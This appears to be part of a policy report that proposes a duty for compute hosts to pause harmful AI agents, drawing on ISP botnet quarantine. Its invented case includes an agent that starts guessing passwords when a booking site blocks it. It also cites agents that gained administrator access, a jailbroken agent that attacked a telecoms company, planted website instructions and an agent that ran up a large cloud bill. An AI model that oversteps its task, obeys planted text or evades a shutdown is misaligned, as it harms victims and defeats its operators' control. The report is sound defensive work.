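Published guidance on AI incidents is little help to a host, which has to judge somebody else's machine, often based on a report from someone it doesn't know. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, May 2026) outlines plans at the US standards institute, NIST, for two sets of recommendations, one on attacks against AI systems and one on misuse and malfunction. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Defending AI Systems* already offers playbooks for containing problems such as planted instructions and stolen cloud credentials, but these are for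 security teams protecting their own systems.

Two proposals come closer. Perez would let a public agency order compute providers and model hosts to interrupt a specified agent when serious harm is imminent. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill that has not passed, would give the Secretary of Homeland Security a similar power over large AI companies. It would apply only to systems that took more than $100 million of computing to develop, and only after an incident such as ten deaths, $100 million of damage or a loss of control. It would also exclude incidents during structured testing, so OpenAI might have argued that the attack on Hugging Face was not covered.

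Both proposals depend on an official issuing an order. In the Hugging Face attack, an agency would have had less than 13 hours to hear of it, find the right company and draft the order before the agents gained administrator access. Requiring hosts to act directly on a victim's report would be faster. Officials could then issue orders to hosts that refuse.

### An invented case

Suppose that at 2.10 on a Saturday morning a hotel chain notices that someone is guessing passwords on its booking servers and has already got into one account. The traffic comes from a machine that a cloud company rents to a small travel firm, which uses an AI agent to collect room prices. Neither the hotel chain nor the cloud company knows whether the travel firm ordered the attack, an outsider hijacked the agent, or the agent started guessing passwords after the booking site blocked it.

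### The trigger

The cloud company should have to investigate when it receives a single detailed report from a victim, a report from another host or a national response team, or an alert from its own monitoring, once an employee has confirmed it. The duty would cover only harms that a host can recognise from technical records, such as break-ins, attacks that overload a server and the spread of malware.

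The ISPs' experience is a strong argument against waiting for repeated reports. The Australian list of repeated sightings missed most infections, and the Dutch rule of waiting for two independent sources would also miss most of them.

However, the reports ISPs received came largely from sinkholes and spam traps, which harmless machines rarely contact. There is no equivalent source of reports about agents. The cloud company doesn't know the hotel chain, and the chain has an interest in the outcome, so its report needs more checking than a sinkhole entry does.

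### The standard of evidence

The hotel chain's report should give the machine's address and port, the times with their time zone, and some lines from its server logs. The cloud company can then check its own traffic records for the same connections without opening the travel firm's files. If the records show those connections and the logs look like an attack, that should be enough for a short pause. The pause should last more than 72 hours only if an employee gives the operator a chance to reply and then concludes that the machine was probably causing the harm.

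The web-hosting experiment supports asking for this much detail, because sending brief reports achieved about as much as sending none. ISPs also learned that misreading a time zone can lead them to the wrong household.

The comparison with ISPs is weak in one respect, because a burst of login attempts can be lawful, unlike contact with a sinkhole. Companies hire security testers to attack their systems, and the night staff who report the attack may not know about the test. The cloud company should therefore lift the pause if the hotel chain's management confirms that it authorized the test.

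### False alarms and automatic action

A cloud company could also use software to look for harmful agents. Suppose it runs 1,000,000 workloads, of which 100 are harmful. The software detects 95 per cent of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the rest:

- True alarms: 100 × 0.95 = 95
- False alarms: 999,900 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000
- Share of alarms that are correct: 95 ÷ (95 + 1,000) ≈ 9 per cent

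If the company suspended every flagged workload automatically, it would stop more than ten harmless customers for each harmful one. Catching all 100 harmful workloads would barely change this ratio. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.01 per cent would help much more, but about half the alarms would still be false.

The same software would work far better for an ISP, because infected computers are more common:

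| | 100 harmful per million | 10,000 harmful per million |
|---|---|---|
| True alarms | 95 | 9,500 |
| False alarms | About 1,000 | 990 |
| Share correct | 9% | 91% |

The right-hand column assumes that one per cent of customers have an infected machine, the rate used earlier for German households. The figure of 100 harmful agents per million is purely illustrative. But if harmful agents are anywhere near that rare, a host cannot safely copy an ISP's automatic quarantine.

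An alarm from the software alone should therefore trigger only steps that a harmless customer would barely notice, such as saving recent traffic records and alerting an employee. If each review took 15 minutes, 1,095 alarms would take about 274 hours. A large company could manage that once a month, but hardly every day.

A victim's report narrows the search. Suppose the company receives 200 reports, of which 80 are genuine, and its traffic check confirms 95 per cent of the genuine ones and wrongly confirms 5 per cent of the rest. It would confirm 76 genuine reports and 6 false ones, so about 93 per cent of the machines it paused would be harmful. On these invented figures, an automatic pause is defensible when nobody is available to review a confirmed report, provided an employee reviews it soon afterwards.

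### The time limit

If a break-in is still under way, the cloud company should have one hour after receiving a complete report to decide whether to pause the machine. This deadline should apply at all times, including nights and weekends. If no employee has decided by then and the traffic records match the report, the company's system should pause the machine automatically. For a lesser harm, such as an agent slowing down a small website, the company could have 24 hours.

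Australia's code set no deadline, and the Australian Government recommended only a "reasonable time". The one-hour deadline is a judgement. It is well under the 13 hours the agents at Hugging Face needed, and twice the time OpenAI now allows its staff to rule out a false alarm in its own systems.

Botnet infections offer little guidance on the exact figure because they often lasted for weeks, so a day's delay mattered less. Some agent attacks last as long. Mascellino (2026), in *Jailbroken AI Agent Ran Two-Week Attack on European Telecom*, reported that an agent built on a DeepSeek model with its safeguards bypassed attacked a European telecoms company for two weeks.

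### The first restriction

The cloud company can begin by blocking traffic from the machine to the hotel chain as soon as it has matched the address and time. The block requires little evidence because the hotel chain could refuse the same traffic at its own firewall, and the travel firm's other work can continue. Like a leaky walled garden, however, it leaves other routes open, so a capable agent might reach the hotel chain through another machine.

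Once the evidence meets the standard, the company should pause the machine, save its memory and files, and delete nothing. It should leave the customer's other machines running unless they are also involved. A broader restriction can disrupt a customer's business, as ISPs learned when quarantine shut down shops' card terminals.

Hosts need to prepare if they are to stop one workload without stopping others. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models, as Perez recounts. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone, and full access did not return until 1 July. A cloud company that cannot tell an agent platform's machines apart might similarly have to stop the whole platform. The duty should therefore require hosts to maintain and test a way of pausing a single workload. Perez also studied past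 incidents in which a stop was possible but nobody made one, and found that for agents the technical means was usually missing, rather than the legal authority.

### Notice to the operator

The cloud company should notify the travel firm as soon as it pauses the machine. The notice should explain what the company has stopped and why, summarise the evidence, and set out how to appeal or get the machine released. M3AAWG's rules for walled gardens also recommend advice tailored to the problem and the customer's past actions.

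Many operators will need the information. In a survey for the Australian Government, 61 per cent of customers whose ISP had warned them of an infection had not known about it until then. About 94 per cent of those who received help found it useful.

Notifying an agent's operator is harder than notifying the owner of an infected household computer, because the agent may read its operator's email and even answer the notice. A hijacker may also control the account. Customers should therefore register a person whom the host can reach by phone, outside the rented system. If the operator is the attacker, they will learn from the notice that they were detected, but the host will already have stopped the machine. The host could still withhold details that would help the attacker avoid detection next time.

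### Conditions for release

ISPs could trust customers to release themselves from quarantine because customers gained nothing from the malware and cleaned up almost as often after self-release as after release by staff. An operator who profits from an agent's attack would fill in the release form and continue the attack.

Even an honest travel firm may benefit if its agent breaks into the booking system and returns with better prices, though the firm never ordered the intrusion. Such an operator more closely resembles the ISP customers with vulnerable servers, some of whom refused to act because they wanted to keep the setting that left them vulnerable.

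Self-release should therefore be available only once, to an identified operator, and only after a minor harm such as overloading a website. The block on traffic to the victim should stay in place. After a break-in, an employee should approve the release once the operator has explained and fixed the cause. A hijacked operator might replace stolen passwords, while one whose agent malfunctioned might restrict what the agent can do.

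The host can check some of these changes, whereas an ISP could not inspect a camera in a customer's living room. Modal, the cloud company whose customer had left an application open, recommends in *A note on the Hugging Face agent incident* requiring a login and limiting outgoing connections to those the application needs. A host could verify both. It could also restart the agent with access to only a few approved sites and watch it for a day, although a patient attacker could wait that long.

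A pause should end after 72 hours unless an employee renews it and gives written reasons. Perez proposes a similar expiry rule for government orders, which would also have to state the conditions for restarting and who may certify that they are met. Automatic updates may have cleaned the computers of customers who waited for an ISP's quarantine to expire. But a frozen machine receives no updates and resumes where it stopped, so an operator's failure to respond should be enough reason to renew the pause.

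### Escalation

An operator whose agent causes harm again within 30 days should lose the right to self-release, even if the new harm is minor. After a third incident, the host should review the whole account and suspend it if the operator cannot explain what happened. This limit on self-release is stricter than the Delft ISP's limit of two because customers who released themselves a second time got clean less often than those who went through staff.

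The host should count incidents by operator rather than by IP address, because agents can change machines even faster than households change IP addresses. If the operator uses an agent platform, the platform should identify which of its customers was responsible, so that one customer's incidents do not count against thousands of others. An operator can still open an account under another name, which is harder for a household with one internet line.

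### Appeal

The travel firm should be able to appeal at any hour to someone who did not make the original decision, and receive an answer within 24 hours. The Delft ISP's abuse desk closed at weekends, but a business may lose far more than a household if suspended for a weekend.

The U.S. House of Representatives' bill would give a company 48 hours to ask for reconsideration and the government five days to answer, and the order would stay in force in the meantime. Keeping it in force makes sense while an attack may resume. But the bill treats the government's silence as a refusal, which gives officials little reason to answer. If a private host misses its deadline to answer, the suspension should end unless a regulator extends it.

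Victims also need a way to appeal. If the cloud company rejects the hotel chain's report, it should explain why, and the hotel chain should be able to ask the regulator to order a pause.

### Reporting of figures

Australia could not tell whether its code worked because ISPs did not have to report results. Hosts should publish at least:

- the number of reports they received, confirmed and rejected;
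- the typical and longest times from report to restriction;
- the number of suspensions they reversed as mistaken;
- the number of released operators whose agents caused harm again within 30 days.

These figures would show how hosts handle reports, but a fall in reports could mean either fewer harmful agents or fewer victims noticing them. ISPs' figures could at least be compared with sinkhole counts from outsiders. The nearest substitute for AI agents is a public database of AI incidents. In about 80 per cent of the 1,213 cases he analysed, Perez found no sign that the AI had been stopped. Since the database relies on published reports, it probably misses many agents that hosts stopped quietly. A regulator could also rent machines, stage harmless attacks between them and report these to the host, much as researchers once tested 22 web-hosting companies.

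### The same attack with three operators

In the invented case, the first hour is the same whoever is responsible, and what happens after that depends on the operator. The hotel chain sends its report at 2.30. The cloud company matches the address and blocks traffic to the chain at 2.40. At 3.15 an employee finds thousands of login attempts in the traffic records, pauses the machine, and texts and phones the travel firm.

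**The travel firm ordered the attack.** Its owner says the attack was an authorised security test, but the hotel chain denies this. The cloud company keeps the machine paused, saves the evidence for the police and checks the firm's other machines. By 5.00 the owner has rented a new machine elsewhere. The duty has preserved evidence and given the hotel chain a few hours to change its passwords, but it has not stopped the attacker for good.

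**An outsider hijacked the agent.** The owner returns the call at 8.00 and finds that someone used a stolen password to change the agent's instructions and start extra machines at her expense. She has a financial reason to cooperate. *The Rise of LLMJacking* (Google Threat Intelligence Group, 2026) reports that hijacked cloud and AI accounts have left victims with six-figure bills. She replaces the passwords and removes the attacker's machines, and the cloud company restores her service that afternoon. This case most resembles an infected home computer, except that the computer's owner usually gets no such bill.

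**The agent acted on its own.** The owner confirms that the agent is his but cannot explain its behaviour. Its records show that it began guessing passwords when the booking site blocked it. He wants new prices by Monday and offers to instruct the agent not to guess passwords again. The agent may ignore that instruction, so the cloud company should ask for more. He removes the agent's ability to submit login forms, and the company restarts it with access to only a few approved sites. If nothing goes wrong by Sunday afternoon, the agent can return to normal work, still without access to the hotel chain's servers.

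### Hospitals and other critical services

If the machine belonged to a hospital and also ran its patient-admission system, pausing it could endanger people who had nothing to do with the attack. But exempting hospitals altogether would be a mistake, because the business customers whom the ISP exempted from quarantine had some of the longest-lasting Mirai infections.

For a critical service such as a hospital, the cloud company should start with the narrow block and immediately phone a contact who is on duty at all hours. It should pause the whole machine only if the hospital agrees or has switched to a backup, or if a regulator decides that the attack is more dangerous than the pause. An ISP could protect emergency calls because it knew how to recognise them, but a cloud company may not know which machines a hospital depends on. Hospitals should therefore register these machines in advance,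 and a regulator should check the list so that other businesses cannot use it to avoid suspension.

Hospitals also need a way to work without the agent. Perez proposes requiring hospitals, banks and utilities to maintain a minimum service, such as sorting patients by urgency or authorising payments, during an AI interruption. Existing US continuity rules do not require them to be able to do this without AI.

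### Small providers

A small GPU rental company may have nobody at work at 3 a.m. on a Saturday to suspend a harmful agent. Germany exempted small telecoms providers from its security agency's orders, but exempting small compute providers would work badly. An attacker can choose an exempt host, whereas infected households did not choose their ISPs with malware in mind.

Small hosts should have the same duty to respond to victims as large ones, but they could share an abuse desk and report in less detail, and they would not have to monitor their networks for harmful agents. Some small Australian ISPs responded more actively than large ones, so small hosts are not necessarily less willing to act. The one-hour limit might still be unrealistic for a very small company until a shared desk exists.

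### Agents that move between providers

When the attacker in the first version of the case moves to another host, the first host should pass on the attacking addresses, the times and any technical traces that could identify the same program, but not the customer's files. The second host should check this report against its own records before acting on it, because otherwise a single mistake could cut off an innocent operator everywhere.

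Voluntary cooperation helped contain Conficker, but a participant quoted by Perez said the group "couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do". A legal duty to exchange reports would be more binding, at least within one country. One named authority should coordinate stops that involve several hosts. South Korea lets the head of any central agency request an emergency shutdown of certain digital services, and Perez doubts that a power spread across so many agencies could work in an emergency.

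Hosts must also confirm who sent a stop order, because someone impersonating the coordinating authority could use one to shut down a competitor or a hospital.

Some agents will escape anyway. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) write in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* that tracing an AI system could be effectively impossible once it has spread to many home computers or a botnet. Hosts could still shut down any copies on rented machines, but ISPs would again have to find infected households.

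### Wrongful suspension and false reports

The most serious objection to the duty is that a wrongful suspension can do harm that no appeal will reverse. If the travel firm's agent also takes bookings, the firm may lose a weekend's sales. If the law fined hosts only for failing to suspend, they would suspend agents at the slightest doubt. The law should therefore also penalise careless suspensions and missed appeal deadlines, while protecting hosts that checked the evidence and acted in good faith.

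A rival could also exploit the system. The hotel chain, if it disliked price comparison, might report ordinary visits to its website as an attack. Traffic records would confirm only that the visits happened, so the host would also have to check whether their pattern and the server logs fit the accusation. Anyone who reports an agent should identify themselves, and the law should penalise knowingly false reports. A host could also have an employee review any report from a company with a record of false ones before acting on it.

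A cleverer rival might plant instructions on its own website that cause the agent to attack the site, and then report a real attack. The host would be right to pause the agent, since it is doing harm and could harm others. Once the cause was clear, the incident should not count against the operator, though the operator would need to make the agent harder to manipulate. Households with infected computers had no reason to worry about this kind of trap.

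### Harm that is over before anyone reports it

An agent can delete a database or make a fraudulent payment in seconds. A one-hour limit would not prevent this, and Perez points out that stopping an agent does not reverse what it has already done. He suggests building delays into some irreversible actions, such as holding large transfers or keeping deleted files recoverable for a time. Banks and software companies would have to do this, because the agent's host cannot.

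Suspension is more useful against attacks that take hours or days, such as those on Hugging Face and the European telecoms company. After a fast attack, it can still preserve evidence and protect the next victim. Nobody knows what proportion of harmful agents stay active long enough for a report to reach their host, and the duty's value depends heavily on that number.

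## What clean-up costs and who should pay

Much of the cost of dealing with customers with infected machines comes from talking to them. In 2007 a medium-sized ISP told van Eeten and Bauer that a call from a customer cost it €8 on average and a call to a customer €16. Emails cost about the same, and other ISPs reported costs in that range. A duty to suspend harmful agents would create similar work for compute providers.

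### What an ISP spends

An ISP can get abuse reports free, as Australian ISPs did from ACMA, but its staff still have to check them, identify the customers and answer complaints. One medium-sized ISP estimated that it spent 1 to 2 per cent of its revenue on security-related customer support and abuse handling.

The quarantine system, or walled garden, is a separate expense. Çetin and colleagues call setting it up and maintaining it a significant investment, but don't give a sum. Much of this cost is presumably the same however many customers an ISP has, so small ISPs pay more per customer. A system that cost €500,000, for instance, would come to 50 cents per customer for an ISP with a million customers, but €50 for one with 10,000.

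Neglect also costs money. When blacklists blocked one ISP's mail servers, the 30,000 calls that followed would have cost about €240,000 at €8 each. The ISP later blocked the channel that infected computers use to send spam directly. An interviewee there said the block itself cost nothing but took years to get approved because the ISP's business units feared upsetting their clients.

### What one quarantine costs

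Over its 1,736 quarantines of 1,208 customers, the ISP in the 2018 study received 1,575 release forms, 2,027 emails and 966 help-desk contacts, which included phone calls, shop visits and online chats. That makes 4,568 contacts, or about 2.6 per quarantine. The study does not price them, so the table applies the 2007 figures:

| Assumption | Total | Per quarantine | Per customer |
|---|---|---|---|
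| Every contact costs €8 | €36,544 | €21 | €30 |
| Every contact costs €16 | €73,088 | €42 | €61 |
| Forms cost nothing, other contacts €8 | €23,944 | €14 | €20 |

The last row may be the most realistic, because most customers released themselves by submitting a form, without help from staff. But wages have risen since 2007, and none of the rows includes the cost of the walled garden itself. Çetin and colleagues suggest that ISPs could save money by allowing self-release more widely, since it worked nearly as well as release by staff.

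In the first randomised Mirai trial, it took five or six quarantines to achieve one additional clean-up. At €30 per customer, each additional clean-up would cost about €170. This estimate is rough because it combines two studies of different malware.

The cost of clean-up is small when spread over all customers. Clayton estimated in 2010 that about 1 per cent of computers would need cleaning each month. If each clean-up cost an ISP €30 and every customer had one computer, the bill would be €3.60 per customer a year. Clayton put an American ISP's yearly profit per customer at $60 to $67, so quarantine would take about 7 per cent of that profit at the exchange rates of the time. ISPs often claimed that a single conversation with a customer wiped out the year's profit from that customer. Clayton found estimates of $20 to $50 for a support call and concluded that the claim was exaggerated, but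 not greatly.

### The competitive trap

An ISP that quarantines its customers pays for all these contacts and may lose some customers to a rival that doesn't quarantine them. Çetin and colleagues describe this as a possible prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by not cooperating, though all would do better if everyone cooperated.

Here is an example with two ISPs and invented numbers. Quarantining costs an ISP 3 units. Each ISP that quarantines saves both ISPs 2 units, because they have less spam to filter and fewer complaints to answer. If only one ISP quarantines, customers worth 1 unit move to the other.

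| | B quarantines | B does not |
|---|---|---|
| **A quarantines** | A gains 1, B gains 1 | A loses 2, B gains 3 |
| **A does not** | A gains 3, B loses 2 | Neither gains or loses |

Each ISP is better off not quarantining, whatever the other does. Both therefore gain nothing, although each would have gained 1 if both had quarantined. Requiring both to quarantine solves this problem because customers can no longer avoid quarantine by switching, and neither ISP can undercut the other by skipping the work. Clayton made a similar point about the industry agreements in Australia, the Netherlands and Germany, under which all ISPs would bear similar costs.

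The example changes if most of the benefit goes to outsiders, such as the websites that bots attack. If each quarantining ISP gives both companies a benefit of only 1, each loses 1 when both quarantine (1 + 1 − 3). They then have no reason to agree on a common rule, even if society would gain from one. Only the law or outside money will make them act. This version is probably more realistic, since Çetin and colleagues expect that the collective benefits of quarantine would not necessarily flow back to the ISPs.

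Lost customers may matter less than ISPs fear. If all 39 customers who threatened to leave the Delft ISP had left, it would have lost roughly $2,500 in yearly profit at Clayton's rates. Replacing them would have cost more, since winning new customers is expensive when nearly every household already has a connection. But each replacement would have had to cost over €900 to match the cost of the 4,568 support contacts at €8 each. Support costs are therefore likely to be the bigger obstacle, and every provider would still have to pay them under a common duty, though none would be at a disadvantage to competitors that do no clean-up.

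A duty also has to specify a minimum response. The Australian code accepted an email to the customer as sufficient, so an ISP that did more was still at a disadvantage to one that only sent the email.

### Who should pay to clean up a household

#### The ISP

An ISP can spread the cost over all its customers and is well placed to reduce it, for example by writing clearer notices. *Security Economics and The Internal Market* (Anderson, Böhme and colleagues, 2008), a report for the EU's network security agency, proposed a fixed scale of damages against ISPs that were slow to respond to requests to remove infected machines, to give them a stronger reason to act. It also proposed that disconnected customers could insist on being reconnected if they accepted full liability.

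Van Eeten and colleagues object that ISPs do not cause the harm. This is a good argument against making ISPs pay for everything their customers' machines do. It is a weaker argument against charging them for delay, because an ISP that ignores a valid report for a week is responsible for that delay.

If acting on a report costs an ISP €21 and only one ignored report in ten leads to a claim, a charge of €100 has an expected cost of €10 per ignored report, so the ISP saves money by doing nothing. The charge would have to exceed €210 to make acting cheaper. A charge that high would need a matching penalty for careless disconnections.

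#### The customer

Owners choose their devices and decide whether to update them, so charging them for clean-up gives them a reason to be careful. In 2010, Comcast's customers could pay McAfee, its antivirus partner, $89.95 for a technician's help. Requests for paid technicians in the 2018 study showed some demand for such services.

People are less willing to pay before anything goes wrong. An ISP told van Eeten and Bauer that under 10 per cent of its customers had bought its virus filter for email. The ISP later gave the filter to all its customers at no extra charge, without working out the cost precisely, because it expected to be better off. A high price for clean-up could also lead owners to delay it while their machines kept harming other people.

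#### The state

Governments in Japan, Germany and Australia paid for part of the work, including Australia's daily reports and the first years of the German advice centre. Few figures for these budgets are public, and a scheme's budget would leave out the time that ISPs' own staff spent on it.

Clayton worked out what a government might pay if it also subsidised the repair. The owner would pay a small fee, so that people still had a reason to be careful, and the government would pay a contractor the rest. The contractor could accept a low price because it would also sell things to the people it helped. Its lowest bid for each case would be:

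(1 − n) × (C − e − vV) − nN − fF

Clayton used these values:

- C, the cost of a clean-up, is $70, and e, the owner's fee, is $30.
- n, the share of owners who buy a new computer instead, is 5 per cent, and N, the profit on each sale, is $100.
- v, the share of the others who buy antivirus software, is 50 per cent, and V, the profit on it, is $42.
- fF, the expected profit from later sales, is $4.

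Clayton's answer is $11.05 per case. These values give $9.05, and fF would have to be $2 to reach $11.05, but the difference hardly affects the argument. If 1 per cent of computers need cleaning each month and half of their owners use the scheme, $11.05 per case comes to 66 cents per computer a year. Clayton compares this with about 92 cents per person for adding fluoride to drinking water.

The estimate depends heavily on the contractor selling antivirus software, which it cannot sell to the owner of an infected camera. Without those sales, the bid rises to $31 and the yearly cost to $1.86 per computer. Setting up, advertising and auditing the scheme would cost extra. Even so, a few dollars per computer would not be an unreasonable public expense if the clean-ups worked.

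ISPs might still resist, because they would be handing their customers to a contractor who could recommend a competitor. Clayton suggests restricting such marketing.

#### The software maker

Van Eeten and Bauer explain that software companies tend to weigh only their own costs when deciding what to spend on security, and have good reasons to release products quickly. Making them pay for the resulting infections would change that calculation. Anderson and colleagues recommended holding software companies liable for flaws they leave unpatched.

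Charging the software maker would not have helped with Conficker, because Microsoft had released a patch before the worm appeared. Microsoft also paid for a good deal of clean-up through its free removal tool, which Clayton assumes dealt with about half the problem. The case for charging the maker is much stronger when a TV box is sold with malware already on it. A foreign manufacturer may be hard to sue, but a law could make the importer or retailer pay instead.

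For ordinary infections, the fairest arrangement is probably for the state to pay for detection, ISPs to pay for contacting customers, and device owners to pay a small fee if they need a technician. Each party would then pay for something it can influence.

### The agent that spent $6,531

In May 2026, someone gave an AI agent full access to an Amazon cloud account and told it to scan DN42, a network run by hobbyists. According to InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails*, the agent chose to order five large machines with very fast connections, then repeated the order several times, which duplicated the whole system. The operator noticed a day later, when Amazon charged their card $6,531.30. Amazon eventually reduced the bill to $1,894. Online commenters estimated that a $5-a-month server could have done the job.

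By default, then, the operator pays, and the provider decides how much to forgive. Amazon gave up about 71 per cent of this bill.

The bill also covered only the machines the agent rented, not harm to others, and would have been about the same if those machines had stood idle. An agent on a $5 server could do far more damage and leave its operator owing $5. The hobbyists, many of whom run DN42 on small rented servers, responded by banning the agent. If the scan had disrupted their network, nothing in the bill would have compensated them.

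Metered billing also gives a cloud company less reason than an ISP to stop harmful activity early. A household usually pays its ISP the same amount whether or not its computer is infected, but a cloud company earns more when a runaway agent rents more machines. The company may have to refund the money or deal with an angry customer, which reduces this difference but does not remove it.

Responsibility for a hijacked account is harder to assign. InfoQ also describes a three-person company that normally paid Amazon $10 to $15 a month. Attackers stole its access keys and used $14,000 worth of AI models in a day. The company had carelessly left permanent keys on a rented machine. But Amazon had made all its models available by default, and its billing data could be up to 24 hours old, so a spending alert could arrive after the money was spent. Amazon's activity log, by contrast, records requests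 to use the models within minutes.

There is a good case for capping what the victim of a hijacking owes and making the cloud company pay the rest. Like the banks that repaid victims of online fraud, a cloud company can reduce the losses itself, with faster alerts and safer default settings. The customer should still pay something, for the same reason that Clayton would charge owners a small fee. The cap should not apply to customers who switched off a spending limit.

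### Paying for detection and reviews

Under a duty to suspend, the compute provider should pay for receiving and checking reports and for reviewing alarms, because it controls how efficiently it does this work. It should recover the cost through its prices. Charging victims for each report would discourage the reports the system depends on.

The cost is small for a large provider. At an assumed €60 an hour, the 274 hours of alarm reviews in the earlier example would cost about €16,400, or less than 2 cents for each of the million workloads.

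Staffing is a bigger problem for small providers because they need someone available at all hours. Keeping one person on duty all year at the same rate costs about €526,000, or over €1,000 per customer for a company with 500 customers. If 50 such companies shared an on-call desk, each would pay about €10,500 a year, or €21 per customer. Without a shared desk, the duty could drive small companies out of the market and increase the largest cloud companies' share of it.

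Like an ISP, a compute provider that suspends customers' agents quickly may lose business to a more lenient competitor, and business customers have more to lose from a suspension than households do. A common duty removes this disadvantage only among the providers it covers.

### Paying for wrongful suspensions

Anyone who suspends a machine carelessly or knowingly files a false report should compensate the operator. An industry fund could cover losses from honest mistakes up to a limit, because providers who had to pay for all of them would hesitate to stop real attacks, while without compensation innocent operators would bear the cost of protecting strangers. If each of the 6 wrongful pauses in the earlier example cost the operator €5,000, the total would be €30,000, or 3 cents for each of the provider's million workloads.

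These numbers are invented, and a few large claims could change them completely. A travel firm might lose a weekend's bookings, while a bank could lose millions in an hour. The fund would therefore need to cap each claim, and businesses with more at stake would have to buy their own insurance or keep a backup system.

### Paying for harm to victims

Harm to outsiders can be far more expensive than the clean-up. *Promoting Public-Private Collaboration to Counter Cyberattacks That Abuse Household IoT Devices* (2026), from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, links about 3 billion yen (roughly $20 million) of online-banking fraud in 2024 to attacks routed through household devices. A fee that covers a provider's abuse desk would cover only a small fraction of losses like these.

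| Possible payer | When it should pay | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Its agent caused the harm, whether on its orders or through poor control | May be unknown, abroad or unable to pay |
| Compute provider | It missed the deadline after a valid report | May suspend too readily if the charge is high |
| Model developer | A defect in the model caused the harm | Hard to prove, and the developer may not control how others run the model |
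| Public or industry fund | Nobody else can pay | Careful operators subsidise careless ones |

The operator should normally pay first, because it chose the task and decided what the agent could access. The owner of an infected home laptop, by contrast, had not given it a task. An operator whose agent was hijacked deserves more leniency, particularly if it had taken reasonable precautions. In the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI was both the operator and the model developer, so there was no need to divide responsibility.

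The provider's share could follow the 2008 proposal for ISPs. The provider would pay a fixed amount for each hour of delay after the deadline, and nothing for harm that happened before it received a report. The objection that the provider did not cause the harm would then be weaker, since it would pay only for its own delay.

#### Deposits

A deposit guarantees that some money is available even if the operator disappears. A provider could set it equal to the customer's daily spending limit, such as $50. This would protect the provider from unpaid bills and give operators a reason to choose low limits. It would do little for victims, because an agent that costs $50 a day to run can cause much larger losses. A deposit large enough to cover a serious break-in would exclude students and small businesses, while a criminal might pay it with a stolen card.

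#### Insurance

Insurance spreads rare, large losses better than a deposit does. If 100 agents in a million each caused $10,000 of harm in a year, the average loss would be $1 per agent, before the insurer's own costs. The insurer could charge less for an agent with narrow permissions and a spending limit, which would reward precautions that a provider might never see.

Insurers would need to know how often agents cause harm and how much that harm costs, but there is very little data on either. One fault in a popular model could also make thousands of agents fail at once, leaving an insurer with far more claims than it had planned for. And since insurers generally do not cover deliberate wrongdoing, victims might get nothing if the operator ordered the agent to attack them.

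It would make sense to require insurance first for agents that can move large sums or control important systems. Agents with low-risk tasks, such as sorting their owner's photographs, have little need for it.

#### A fund for the remaining cases

Some victims will never find the operator, or will find that the operator has no money. A fund financed by a small levy on compute providers could compensate them, then try to recover the money from the operator or from a provider that missed its deadline. The levy should be higher for providers with a poor record, since a flat rate would make careful providers pay for the rest. But a provider's record should depend on how it handled reports rather than how many it received. Otherwise, providers would have a reason to make reporting difficult.
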